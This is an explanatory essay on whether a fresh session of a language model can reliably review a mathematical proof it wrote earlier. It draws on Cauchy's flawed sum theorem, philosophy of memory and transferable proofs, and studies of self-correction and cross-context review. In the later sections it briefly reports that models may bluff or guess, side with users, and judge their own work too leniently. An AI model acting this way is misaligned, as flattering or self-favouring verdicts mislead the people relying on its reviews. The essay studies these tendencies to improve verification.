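# Can a fresh AI instance verify a mathematical proof it has no memory of writing?

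## What does it mean for a model to review a proof it does not remember?

A mathematical proof is an argument that a statement follows from definitions and from results that mathematicians already accept. Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write proofs of research-level statements. Someone has to check these proofs, but expert readers are scarce and slow. An easier alternative is to paste the finished proof into a new conversation with the same model, which has no memory of writing it, and ask whether the proof is correct.

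In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics preprints and asked OpenAI's GPT models to settle them. The models produced 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples. A new instance of the same model then received each attempt, along with the paper the conjecture came from, and judged 84% of the attempts correct. The researchers checked the reviews for obvious problems but did not attempt true verification, which they wrote would need experts. How much we can learn from the 84% figure therefore depends on what kind of reviewer the new instance is.

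### What carries over between sessions

A model's output depends on its weights and its context. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, set during training, and every copy of the model has the same ones. They hold the knowledge the model can use without looking anything up, which Anthropic's introductory lesson *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* calls parametric memory. Ordinary conversation doesn't change the weights. There is at least one exception in research, as *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports a model that edited its own weights and became 6.6 points more accurate on unseen problems. But that experiment gave the model access to its weights, which a chat window does not.

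The context is the text a model can use when it produces its next output: its instructions, any files, and the conversation so far. Anthropic's developer page *Context windows* compares it to working memory and gives a limit of one million tokens (word fragments) for the company's larger models, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

A session is one continuous run of a model, in which everything said so far is available to it as text. According to Anthropic's *Messages examples*, the interface through which programs call Claude is "stateless", so the program resends the whole conversation at every turn. A programmer can even make up earlier turns that Claude never wrote. So a model "remembers" writing a proof only in the sense that its input includes a transcript containing the proof. A new session starts without that transcript, and the old session did not change the model's weights, so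 the model retains nothing from it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) describes this as "zero memory of prior sessions", whether a second or a year has passed.

Even within one session, the record can be incomplete. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Newer Claude models keep that reasoning in the context on later turns, but the software removes it for older ones, so an older model that reviews its proof one turn later sees the proof without the reasoning behind it. Long sessions also undergo compaction, in which the model writes a summary that replaces the original conversation and may leave out details.

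A fresh instance is a model started in a new session with no access to the session that produced the proof. It has the same weights as the instance that wrote the proof, so it has learned the same theorems, including any it learned slightly wrong, and presumably tends to call the same steps obvious. It has no record of the failed approaches, the doubts about a lemma, the user's hints, or the instruction to keep trying until something worked. Two fresh instances can still disagree about the same proof, because models generate text partly at random.

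Three kinds of review are worth keeping apart:

- same-session review, by the session that wrote the work, with its history still visible
- fresh-session review, by a fresh instance of the model that wrote the work
- cross-model review, by a different model

Song's definition of fresh-session review is strict. The reviewer gets the finished work and a standard prompt, and sees no conversation history, no intermediate reasoning and none of the instructions that produced the work. (Song tested code, documents and presentation scripts, not proofs, and whether the fresh session helps is a separate matter from what it is.)

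### Saved notes

Chat products can save notes between conversations, so a model in a new chat may still have information about a proof it wrote earlier. Claude writes something down in one conversation, and the software inserts it at the start of the next, before the user's first message. Anthropic's lesson calls this written memory. ChatGPT has had saved memories since April 2024. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a later addition, a background process that reads many past chats and writes notes from them. Deleting the chat in which ChatGPT wrote a proof may not delete a note about the proof, because saved memories are stored separately from the chat history, according to OpenAI's help pages.

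If a saved note reads "Lemma 3 checked, holds for all n", the new instance has not checked Lemma 3 in any session it can see. It can trust the note or check the lemma itself, just as if a stranger had written the note. Trusting it is risky because, as OpenAI reports, saved memories tend to go stale and become incorrect. A note about a lemma can easily become wrong if someone revises the lemma after the note is saved. Anyone who wants a fresh-session review should turn the memory feature off, or at least look at what it inserts.

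### The task and its two errors

The reviewer receives a statement, the definitions of its terms, a proof, and the outside results that the proof cites, and returns a verdict. In *FaithSieve* (2026), the reviewer receives a problem and a proof cut into $n$ steps, and returns either "correct" or the number of the first step that makes the proof mathematically unreliable. Reviewers can then be scored on whether they tell good proofs from bad and, on a harder measure, whether they also find the right step. A reviewer that rejects a wrong proof for a bad reason does well only on the easier score. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (Le Duc and Liberti, 2025) describes a system in which separate instances of one OpenAI model write and check proofs, and a rejection must include the position of the flaw and evidence for it.

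A reviewing model needs more than two verdicts, because a prompt that offers only "correct" and "incorrect" makes it easy to call a proof correct after finding no error, even if the model hasn't checked every step. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) lets each step be open, verified or flawed. The model may call a step flawed only if it can show the flaw, such as a false statement or an invalid inference. If it merely fails to fill in a hard step, the step stays open. The proof passes only when every step is verified.

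The proof must also prove the right statement. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) checks for this separately and fails a submission that adds a hypothesis, reaches a weaker conclusion or handles only one of the required cases. The statement itself can also be faulty. Some of the counterexamples that Jenne and colleagues collected were as simple as a graph with a single vertex. Such an example may refute a conjecture as written but not the claim its authors intended.

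A reviewer can err by accepting a wrong proof (false acceptance) or rejecting a correct one (false rejection). A reviewer that rejects everything never commits a false acceptance, so neither rate is informative without the other. False rejections are not rare. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' prose proofs into a language a computer can check. Of the 56 proofs that experts judged fully correct, the system marked 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete. In a research-level case from Sun, the reviewing model rejected a valid proof because the proof assumed a certain subgroup was linear. Specialists in that area assume this by convention, but the model lacked that background knowledge.

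The usual statistical names for these errors are easy to misread. Sun uses "false positive" for a pedantic rejection, since there a positive is a detected flaw, while *LeanSide* seems to use it for passing a bad proof. Anyone comparing error rates across papers has to check what each one counts as a positive.

Everything so far concerns informal proofs, which mathematicians publish in ordinary prose that leaves routine steps to the reader. The reviewer must judge whether each gap really is routine. A formal proof leaves no such gaps, because it is written in a formal language so that a program such as Lean or Coq can check every step. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) let a Claude model write Coq proofs about software. They counted a proof only when Coq's kernel, the core program that checks the inferences, accepted it, regardless of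 the model's own opinion of it. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

### A false theorem with a convincing proof

In 1821 Augustin-Louis Cauchy published *Cours d'Analyse*, a textbook for students at the École Polytechnique. The mathematician Niels Henrik Abel recommended it to every analyst who loves rigour. In modern terms, one of its theorems is that if every term of a convergent series is a continuous function of $x$, then the sum is also continuous. Abel pointed out in 1826 that this theorem "suffers exceptions" (Katz, 2021, *A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours*).

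Some notation is needed. Let $s_n(x)$ be the sum of the first $n$ terms, $s(x)$ the sum of the whole series, and $r_n(x) = s(x) - s_n(x)$ the remainder. The series converges at $x$ if, for any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, the size of $r_n(x)$ stays below $\varepsilon$ from some $n$ onwards. The sum is continuous at $x$ if, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, the change $|s(x+h) - s(x)|$ is below $\varepsilon$ for every small enough $h$. The proof, adapted from the version in nLab's *Cauchy sum theorem*, an entry in a collaborative mathematics wiki, is short:

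> Fix $x$ and $\varepsilon$. For any $n$ and $h$,
>
> $$|s(x+h) - s(x)| \le |r_n(x+h)| + |s_n(x+h) - s_n(x)| + |r_n(x)|.$$
>
> The series converges at $x+h$ and at $x$, so for large $n$ the first and last terms are each below $\varepsilon/3$. As a finite sum of continuous functions, $s_n$ is continuous, so for small $h$ the middle term is below $\varepsilon/3$. The total is below $\varepsilon$, so $s$ is continuous at $x$.

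The inequality is right, the remainders shrink as $n$ grows, and a finite sum of continuous functions is continuous. A reader who checks the proof one sentence at a time will find every sentence before the last one true, and the conclusion will then seem to follow by routine calculation.

The trouble is in "for large $n$". How large $n$ must be depends on the point, and one of the two points is $x+h$, so $n$ depends on $h$. But how small $h$ must be depends on which function $s_n$ is in play, so $h$ depends on $n$. The proof needs one $n$ and one range of $h$ that suit all three terms together, and nothing guarantees that they exist. Written out with quantifiers, the theorem assumes

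$$\text{for every } x \text{ there is an } N \text{ such that } |r_n(x)| < \varepsilon/3 \text{ for all } n \ge N,$$

whereas the proof uses

$$\text{there is an } N \text{ such that, for every } x,\ |r_n(x)| < \varepsilon/3 \text{ for all } n \ge N.$$

The phrase "for large $n$" could mean either the first line, where $N$ may depend on the point, or the second, where the same $N$ must work for every point.

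A concrete series shows that the gap is fatal. On the interval $[0,1]$ take

$$x + (x^2 - x) + (x^3 - x^2) + (x^4 - x^3) + \cdots$$

Every term is a polynomial, so it is continuous. Neighbouring terms cancel, leaving $s_n(x) = x^n$. For $x$ below 1 the powers shrink towards 0, so the sum is 0. At $x = 1$ every power is 1, so the sum is 1. The series converges at every point of the interval, but its sum is discontinuous at $x = 1$.

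At $x = 1$ with $\varepsilon = 1$, the proof requires each of its three terms to be below 1/3. The remainder at 1 is zero for every $n$, which leaves two terms to control. For $n = 11$, the middle term is below 1/3 at points less than about 0.036 below 1, such as 0.97. But the remainder at 0.97 has size $0.97^{11}$, about 0.72, which is too big. Getting it below 1/3 takes $n = 37$, and for $s_{37}$ the middle term is below 1/3 only within about 0.011 of 1, which rules out 0.97. Moving closer to 1 pushes $n$ up again, to 110 at 0.99 and 1,099 at 0.999. At a distance $t$ below 1, the remainder has size $(1-t)^n$ and the middle term has size $1 - (1-t)^n$. These add up to 1 for every $n$ and $t$, so they can never both be below 1/3.

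The standard repair is to assume the second quantified line for every $\varepsilon$. This assumption is called uniform convergence, and it makes the same three-term argument work because $n$ no longer depends on $h$. nLab credits the repaired theorem to Philipp von Seidel in 1847.

Writing out the quantifiers locates the bad step but doesn't settle whether the theorem is true, because a true theorem can have a bad proof. The powers of $x$ settle that by refuting the theorem, though they don't locate the bad step. nLab shows a mechanical way to keep track of the quantifiers, which is to give $n$ and $h$ a new name each time the proof introduces them. The final inequality then contains $n$, $n'$ and $n''$ where the proof needs a single $n$, which makes the error visible. Sun's method for models is based on the similar idea that making the reviewer write out the details of each step exposes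 errors it would otherwise miss.

Cauchy's theorem itself would be a nearly worthless test for a present-day model, because it is a textbook example that a fresh instance can reject from parametric memory without reading the proof. The same swap of quantifiers inside an unfamiliar lemma on page 30 is a fairer test, because the model has nothing to recall and must check the proof.

Historians also still dispute whether Cauchy was wrong. In 1853 he restated the theorem, now requiring that a certain sum "always" become infinitely small, and he discussed a series like Abel's at the point $x = 1/n$, which moves as $n$ grows. Katz sets out a reading on which "always" includes points infinitely close to one another. On that reading, Cauchy's condition amounts to uniform convergence and the 1853 theorem is true; nLab reports a similar defence of the 1821 original. *Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum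 theorem, and foundational paradigms* (2017) adds that Cauchy's own procedures involve no alternating quantifiers, so the $\varepsilon$ version above is a translation. A reviewer therefore needs the definition of "converges" along with the proof, because the same lines can be valid under one meaning and invalid under another, and a fresh instance cannot look back to see which meaning the writer intended.

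## Does checking a proof require remembering how it was found?

Someone checking line 40 of a proof may need to remember that line 12 held. They might also want to know how the proof came about, such as which approaches failed, what the author meant by a symbol, or which lemma took a week. A fresh instance can keep track of line 12 within its own session, so it lacks only this history. Philosophers have written far more about remembering earlier steps than about remembering the history, but their arguments also help show whether the history matters.

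### Memory inside a long deduction

René Descartes took up the problem in *Rules For The Direction of The Mind*, an unfinished treatise of the 1620s. He recognised two routes to certainty. In intuition, the mind grasps something simple all at once, such as that a triangle has three sides. In deduction it moves from one intuition to the next, like someone inspecting a long chain link by link. By the last link the early ones are out of view, so deduction has to borrow its certainty from memory. (David Hume later treated the length of a demonstration as a reason for doubt.)

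In Rules 7 and 11, Descartes explains how to rely less on memory. Suppose someone has worked out how A relates to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. They don't yet see how A relates to E, and can't work it out unless they remember all four relations. He advises running through the series repeatedly, until they can pass from the first to the last so quickly that they need almost no memory. They must also do this without interruption, because a single omission breaks the chain.

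The false proof of Cauchy's theorem shows why it matters to read a proof through without interruption, since only a reader who keeps track of $n$ from one inequality to the next will see the error. The reader doesn't need to know how Cauchy found the argument, because anyone who has the steps can go back over them. In Rule 16 Descartes recommends writing for this purpose, so that "absolutely nothing" is left to memory. A model with the whole proof in its context is in roughly the same position as a reader with a written proof, although it still has to connect distant steps, such as lines 12 and 40.

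Descartes warned against haste, but repetition may also be a problem, because someone who rehearses a flawed argument until they can go through it smoothly may only get better at overlooking the flaw.

In *Content Preservation* (1993), Tyler Burge starts from Descartes' chain, sets certainty aside, and asks what kind of knowledge a long proof gives. He thinks this knowledge is a priori, meaning that its justification does not draw on sense experience. One objection is that we know only from experience how reliable memory is, so a proof that relies on memory seems to need an empirical premise.

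Burge answers that relying on memory is different from reasoning about it. A mathematician who uses Lemma 3 on page 20 argues directly from the lemma, without adding the premises that she remembers proving it and that her memory is usually right. *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori* (Christensen and Kornblith, 1997) quotes him as saying that memory "supplies the propositions that serve as links in the demonstration itself". All reasoning takes time and so uses memory. If every use of memory added a premise about memory, all reasoning would depend on such premises, a conclusion Burge finds unacceptable.

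*Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* (Graham, 2018) explains that memory of this kind preserves a justification but never creates one. If an instance reviews its proof in the same session by recalling that it already settled Lemma 3, it adds nothing to the case for Lemma 3, and if the original check was careless, the memory of it is no better. To add something, the instance must check the lemma again, which requires the lemma and its proof, and a fresh instance has those too.

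Christensen and Kornblith object that human memory does more than preserve information. Psychologists find that people reconstruct what they remember, and that their other beliefs affect what they store and retrieve. Christensen and Kornblith imagine Sam, who once learned for good reasons that the Vikings reached North America before Columbus, but has forgotten those reasons. He still remembers the fact only because it fits with a crackpot's book that credits the Vikings with inventing the electric light bulb. The book takes no position on who arrived first, so it was never his evidence. They still judge that his belief is now unjustified, because unjustified beliefs keep it in his memory.

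Philosophers still dispute what memory preserves. Lawlor's *Memory, anaphora, and content preservation* (2002) defends Burge and proposes a mechanism by which memory could preserve content. Frise's *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory* (2017) raises three dilemmas for the view that memory preserves justification, drawing partly on cognitive psychology. Christensen and Kornblith say human memory is not a filing system, but a session's transcript is closer to one, since the software returns earlier lines word for word. When the transcript is compacted, though, the summary might state a lemma more strongly than the session proved it.

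### What a later session inherits

Burge saw a parallel between memory and testimony. In Malmgren's (2006) version, if someone has a justification for a belief and all goes well, then their later self has it too, and so does a person they tell. A fresh instance has the same weights as the writer, but it is in the position of the person who is told, because a later self inherits a justification through memory and no memory connects the two sessions.

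According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, Burge gave up his 1993 view that even a priori justification could pass from speaker to hearer, because the hearer must first perceive the words. But a written proof contains an argument as well as a claim, so a fresh instance can get its own justification by working through the argument. If it instead accepts a lemma because the text asserts it, its justification is no better than the writer's.

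### Proofs that need no history

Kenny Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, argues that mathematicians already insist on "transferable" proofs, meaning that a relevant expert will come to believe the conclusion just by considering the steps, without having to trust the author. It must not matter how the author found those steps. Descartes similarly wrote in Rule 2 (translated in *Philosophical Essays and Correspondence*) that someone with a certain and evident argument could explain it so as to convince anyone who disagreed.

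Easwaran was answering a puzzle from the philosopher Don Fallis, who asked why mathematicians reject probabilistic proofs, whose chance of error can be tiny. Mathematicians accept proofs with gaps and proofs thousands of pages long, even though these may well contain errors.

The main example is the Miller–Rabin test for whether a large number $N$ is prime. The tester picks smaller numbers at random and uses each in a quick calculation that can show $N$ is composite. This never happens if $N$ is prime, but if $N$ is composite, it happens for at least three quarters of the smaller numbers. The probability that $k$ independent picks all fail to detect a composite $N$ is therefore at most $1/4^k$, which for 15 picks is less than one in a billion.

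Suppose a fresh instance receives the 15 picks and the calculations. It can verify every calculation and still have no good reason to believe that $N$ is prime. Up to a quarter of the smaller numbers may fail to expose a composite $N$, and someone could have filled the list with those. The list is convincing only if someone chose it at random, and the instance can't tell that from the numbers. The instance could make its own picks, but then it would be repeating an experiment. Easwaran calls such results reproducible but not transferable.

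A reviewer can assess an ordinary deductive proof without knowing how it was found, though some other arguments do require that knowledge. Whether a step is valid doesn't depend on how the author thought of it, even if it came from a dream. On Easwaran's account, then, a reviewer who doesn't remember the proof being written is not at a disadvantage, and a deductive proof that convinces only people who saw it being written is flawed.

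The account has critics. Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, argues that probabilistic arguments are transferable on any suitable definition. Fallis, in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, concedes that Easwaran found a gap in his argument, which had considered only the goals of individual mathematicians. D'Alessandro (2023), in *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, notes that mathematicians accept some proofs that contain mistakes, as long as other experts could correct them. An expert who notices such a mistake won't be convinced by the steps as written, so D'Alessandro proposes a weaker standard, corrigibility. This standard doesn't require the author's memory either, since other experts can make the repairs, but it suggests that a reviewer should report whether an error looks repairable.

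The requirement that the reader be a relevant expert is harder for a fresh instance to meet. Which gaps are acceptable depends on the reader. Easwaran notes that a set theorist may be happy with "a straightforward application of the Axiom of Choice" where a number theorist would want the details. Convincing the experts isn't enough either, because a whole field can share a bad habit of reasoning, as he suggests arguably happened in real analysis in the early nineteenth century. Copies of one model are a bit like a field whose members all had the same education, though how far their errors overlap has to be measured.

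### Proofs too long to survey

Four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Appel and Haken proved this result, the four-colour theorem, in 1976. They reduced the problem to 1,834 cases, which a computer took over a month to check.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this was not a proof in the traditional sense, because no mathematician could survey it (go through all of it step by step). The lecture slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind* quote his conclusion that anyone who accepts the theorem is "committed to changing the sense of the underlying concept of 'proof'". He thought mathematicians could know the theorem only from experience (a posteriori), because they had to trust the computer and its program.

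Burge replied in a 1998 lecture, *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds*, which Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, summarise and defend. He treated the computer much as he had treated memory. Appel and Haken knew exactly what the program did, and could in principle have said at any moment which case it was on and what it was doing with it. The machine was carrying out their own reasoning, only faster. They could therefore rely on it without a premise about the reliability of computers, unless they had reason to think it was malfunctioning. (Burge's later change of mind about testimony presumably weakens this claim, since someone has to read the printout.)

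In practice, people often accept such proofs on much looser grounds. In his 2009 blog post *the four color theorem*, the computer scientist Richard Lipton notes that some details of the proof were wrong and needed fixing. He tends to believe the proof anyway, without first-hand knowledge, and mentions that he knows Appel's son well.

Tymoczko's requirement is that a reader can get through the proof, whoever found it, so whether a fresh instance meets it depends on the proof's length. Most papers fit easily into a context of a million tokens, but the classification of finite simple groups, at around 10,000 pages by dozens of mathematicians, does not. Easwaran notes that no one person has been able to follow it all. A model would need many sessions to review it, each relying on the others' verdicts for the parts it hadn't read, as human mathematicians already rely on one another. The proof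 can still be transferable in Easwaran's sense, because a reader doesn't have to take any particular step on trust.

### Two copies as prover and sceptic

In *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction*, Catarina Dutilh Novaes describes a proof as a dialogue between a prover, who tries to establish the theorem, and a sceptic, who tries to block it. The sceptic looks for a counterexample to each step, a case where the earlier lines are true and the new one is false. If no step has a counterexample, the proof is what she calls a winning strategy in *A precis of the dialogical account of deduction* (2015), meaning that the prover wins whatever the sceptic does and whatever outside information they bring in.

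A sceptic can easily refute the prover's argument for Cauchy's false theorem. If the prover offers $n = 37$, which makes the remainder small enough at the point 0.97, the sceptic can move to 0.99, where $n = 37$ is too small. The sceptic can do the same for any $n$ the prover offers. This takes only the text of the proof and the freedom to choose points, so the sceptic doesn't need to know how the prover found the argument.

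Mathematicians play both roles, for example in peer review. Dutilh Novaes discusses the case of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, where a referee's questions in 1993 exposed a gap that took about a year to close. Authors also play the sceptic themselves when they anticipate objections, an idea she calls the "built-in opponent". In *Deductive proofs* (2012) she connects it with Easwaran's transferability. The connection makes sense, since a proof that answers every objection in advance should convince a reader who doesn't trust the author.

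Two copies of one model could fill the roles of prover and sceptic. French's *Prover-Skeptic Games and Logical Pluralism* describes the participants as having opposite goals, which a prompt can supply. Le Duc and Liberti already assign proving and checking to separate instances. A fresh instance may even suit the sceptic's role, because its context doesn't include the instruction to get the theorem proved. It also doesn't have to believe the premises, since on Dutilh Novaes's account a participant can draw consequences from an opponent's claims without accepting them.

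But a prompt can't supply an objection that neither copy would think of. A winning strategy has to beat every possible sceptic, and a copy is only one of them. It has the same weights as the prover and may find the same steps obvious. Two copies can play the game, but it is a weaker test of a proof than a game against a sceptic who knows different things.

The dialogue is also partly cooperative, because the sceptic's objections push the prover to be clearer. A single fresh-session review loses most of this cooperation. If the reviewer asks what a symbol means, nobody answers unless the user takes the question back to the session that wrote the proof. Some sceptics object to everything, and Sun's rule that the reviewer must show the flaw is a sensible defence against them.

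### What the text leaves out

A reviewer who didn't write the proof lacks some information, including the intended meaning of terms. For example, "Every nonzero ring has a maximal ideal" is a standard theorem if rings must have a multiplicative identity, but it is false otherwise. The user may have settled the definition thirty turns before the proof appeared, and a fresh instance that guesses wrong will reject a correct proof. The linear subgroup in Sun's example caused the same problem, though in that case a whole specialty shared the unstated convention.

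The reviewer also doesn't know which steps were hard. Easwaran takes an example from Fallis about Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (roughly, that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency). Gödel's argument relied on the claim that his proof of the first incompleteness theorem could be carried out inside a formal system. He had proved the first theorem only informally, and a full proof of the second came years later. A reader who gave every sentence equal attention could easily pass over the claim that needed the most work.

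An author usually remembers which steps of a proof were hard, though a model's session may have no record of this if the software has removed its earlier reasoning. But errors are not always in the hard steps. An author may recheck the lemma that took a week and skip a line that seemed obvious, and the error in Cauchy's proof is in such a line, "for large $n$".

Most of what the reviewer lacks can go into the text. Definitions and conventions should certainly go in, because nobody can check a proof without them and they don't suggest a verdict. It's better to leave out a note that Lemma 3 has already passed, since that would bias the reviewer. A list of difficult steps is harder to decide on, because it would help the reviewer find the delicate places but might draw attention away from everything else.

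### Does the model check or only imitate checking?

A critic may doubt that the fresh instance checks anything. Models learn from text in which people write "this follows from Lemma 2", and a model can produce that sentence whether or not the step follows. If this is right, remembering the whole session would not help, because it would only give the model more text to imitate.

One reply is to set aside what the model understands and look at its verdicts. Easwaran's discussion of probabilistic tests gives a useful standard. Someone who believes that their ticket in a million-ticket lottery has lost is almost certainly right, but their belief would be the same if it had won. A good test has to respond to the facts. For a reviewer, this means

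$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{proof correct}) \text{ is high and } P(\text{accept} \mid \text{proof wrong}) \text{ is low.}$$

If 95 of 100 proofs are correct, a reviewer that accepts all of them is right 95% of the time but is no better than the ticket holder. A reviewer that meets both conditions gives useful verdicts however it works internally. Demanding more of a model than of human referees would be odd, and Fallis acknowledges that mathematicians reading a paper mostly check only certain steps.

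I think this reply works, but it doesn't make the model's verdict equivalent to a proof. Burge considers a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody else can follow. If the genius has a good enough track record, others have inductive grounds for believing the results, as they might trust a thermometer. Duede and Davey say that this falls short of mathematical knowledge. They say the same of language models, because nobody can follow what the models are doing the way Appel and Haken could follow their program. They argue that a model's proof can give us mathematical knowledge only if a person, or a program whose workings people understand, checks it.

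The track record also has to come from suitable proofs. Famous errors like Cauchy's are no use because the model may already know them, and it might reject a badly written proof just because of how it reads. A better test uses pairs of unfamiliar proofs that are identical except for one step. For example, one proof might assume uniform convergence and the other only pointwise convergence. A reviewer that accepts both is probably going by how the proofs read. If it reliably rejects only the flawed proof across many such pairs, it's hard to see what the user would gain from calling this imitation.

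## Does a fresh session review better than the one that wrote the work?

If an expert can judge a proof without knowing how its author found it, a fresh instance loses little by not seeing the session that produced it. Several research groups expect a fresh instance to review better, because seeing the session may make a reviewer too lenient. But controlled tests on code and documents have given mixed results, and nobody seems to have published such a test on proofs.

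### Why a fresh session might help

If a session's context includes three pages of reasoning towards Lemma 3, the model is more likely to write that Lemma 3 holds, even if the reasoning is wrong. Song compares this to anchoring, people's tendency to let the first information they receive influence later judgments.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind found something similar with proofs. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), they report that their model could recognise flaws it had overlooked while writing a solution, once they separated the solution from the reasoning behind it and added suitable prompts. They suggest that a long stretch of reasoning may misleadingly support a wrong solution, and also that training encourages the model to guess or bluff. If training is the cause, the improvement may come from asking the model to check a solution instead of producing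 one, and a well-worded request in the same session might work just as well.

Feng and colleagues built this separation into an agent called Aletheia, which writes, checks and revises solutions in separate steps. It scored 93% on 30 olympiad-level proof problems. Without the agent, the same base model scored lower at every amount of computation they tried. But Aletheia also revises its solutions and can decline to answer, so we can't tell from the score how much hiding the reasoning contributed.

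Models also tend to agree with people. Developers train them partly on human ratings, and Song cites research finding that models trained this way agree more than they criticise. The research also found that models rate their own text above other people's. In a long session where the user and the model have settled on an approach, any objection contradicts them both. Song expected these tendencies to weaken in a fresh session, where nobody tells the reviewer that it wrote the work, but didn't measure them.

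The last reason is that a fresh session has a shorter context. Models make less use of material in the middle of a long context, and their accuracy tends to fall as the input grows. Song puts a typical working session at more than 50,000 tokens, compared with about 5,000 for a fresh review. The reduction is smaller for a long proof, because the reviewer still has to read all of it.

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how a wrong attempt in the context affects a model that then tries the same problem. The prompt told the model to check the attempt before writing its own solution. On ten problems from a 2024 American mathematics contest, one wrong attempt cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, from 52% to 18%. Stronger models hardly changed. GPT-5 went from 89% to 88%, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%. On a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers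 to make 24, the models' new solutions resembled the wrong attempt in structure, even when the prompt said the attempt was wrong.

This experiment tested solving, and reviewing may be different. It also suggests a limit on how much a fresh session can help, because a reviewer has to read the proof, and if the proof is wrong, the reviewer has a wrong attempt in its context from the start. A fresh session removes only the abandoned attempts and the discussion around them.

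### Can models correct themselves?

The best-known early study, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), found that models became less accurate when they reviewed their own answers and answered again. On school-level word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89% after two. Llama 2, a weaker model from Meta, fell from 62% to 36.5% after two rounds. GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

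Earlier researchers reported gains from self-correction, but they used the known correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising, which kept it from changing answers that were already right. A later survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), concluded that self-correction works where reliable external feedback is available.

These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the models are more than three years old and the word problems required numerical answers rather than proofs. Huang and colleagues also didn't compare a fresh session with the original one. If their models failed because they couldn't tell good reasoning from bad, a new session would not have helped.

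Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tried to find out whether models can't correct an error or merely don't. The experiment placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. For example, the user might say that 1 + 1 is 3, or the model's reply might already contain that claim. Tsui defined the "self-correction blind spot" as

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's own reply})}{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{same error in the user's message})}.$$

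The value is 0 if the model recovers equally often in both cases, and 1 if it recovers from some of the user's errors but none of its own. The average across 14 models without built-in extended reasoning was 0.645. On word problems with planted mistakes, these models reached the right answer 88% of the time when the mistake was in the user's message and 18% when it was in their own reply.

The models could evidently correct many of these errors, since adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%. Tsui attributes the problem to training data, because the example conversations used to train such models rarely include anyone making a mistake and then correcting it.

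Tsui's models continued their own replies without being asked to review them, so the 64.5% doesn't measure the gain from moving a proof to a fresh session, where it arrives in the user's message. A same-session reviewer is asked to look for errors, and that request may have much the same effect as "Wait".

Most of the errors were also planted. In a separate test, Tsui took mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models then reached the right answer in only 4% to 11% of cases. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on how many of their own errors the models had the knowledge to catch. The figure is discouraging for anyone hoping that a fresh session will find a model's real mistakes, although much larger models might do better.

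The blind spot was small or even negative in newer models, which reason at length before answering. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on such reasoning did slightly better on word problems when the error was in its own reply (92%) than when it was in the user's message (89%). These models often write "Wait" without prompting.

That doesn't rule out a gain for reasoning models. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models, including reasoning models, judge their own code less accurately in the conversation that produced it than in a new context. A model could be good at correcting slips while working on a problem but still lenient when judging its finished work, because these are different tasks.

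### The Cross-Context Review experiment

Song's experiment comes closest to testing fresh-session review directly. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, but no proofs. Each piece then received five planted errors, 150 in all, including wrong facts, internal contradictions and important omissions. For example, one function for counting business days treated Saturday as a working day.

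The same model reviewed every piece under four conditions, three times each, for a total of 360 reviews. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the reviewer's findings that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

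F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, so a reviewer can't score well by flagging every line or by reporting only the one error it is sure of. Fresh-session reviewers, who saw only the finished work, reported an average of 4.5 findings per piece, and 1.4 of them matched planted errors. Their precision was 31.5% and their recall was 27.1%. Same-session reviewers also matched 1.4 errors per piece but reported 5.6 findings, so their precision was lower, at 26.2%.

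These are the F1 scores from the revised version of the paper, in per cent:

| Review | What the reviewer saw | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work | 37.2 | 25.0 | 23.7 | 28.6 |
| Fresh session with the request | The work and the prompt that produced it | 23.8 | 20.8 | 26.9 | 23.8 |
| Same session | The work and the full history | 25.7 | 28.6 | excluded | 27.1 |
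| Same session, second review | The work, the full history and the first review | 18.7 | 22.5 | 23.9 | 21.7 |

The first version of the paper claimed that fresh-session review beat all three alternatives. It reported a significance test only for run 1 and said that the same ranking held in every run. Song later checked the records and found that fresh-session review ranked first only in run 1.

Song also found a problem with the third same-session run. In that run, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files, so Song couldn't confirm that they were unedited model output. The run scored only 19.4%, and including it would make the advantage over same-session review statistically significant (p = 0.043). Without it, the advantage is 1.5 points and p is 0.26, so a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time if the two methods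 were equally good. Excluding the run was right, though Song describes the remaining runs as unverified.

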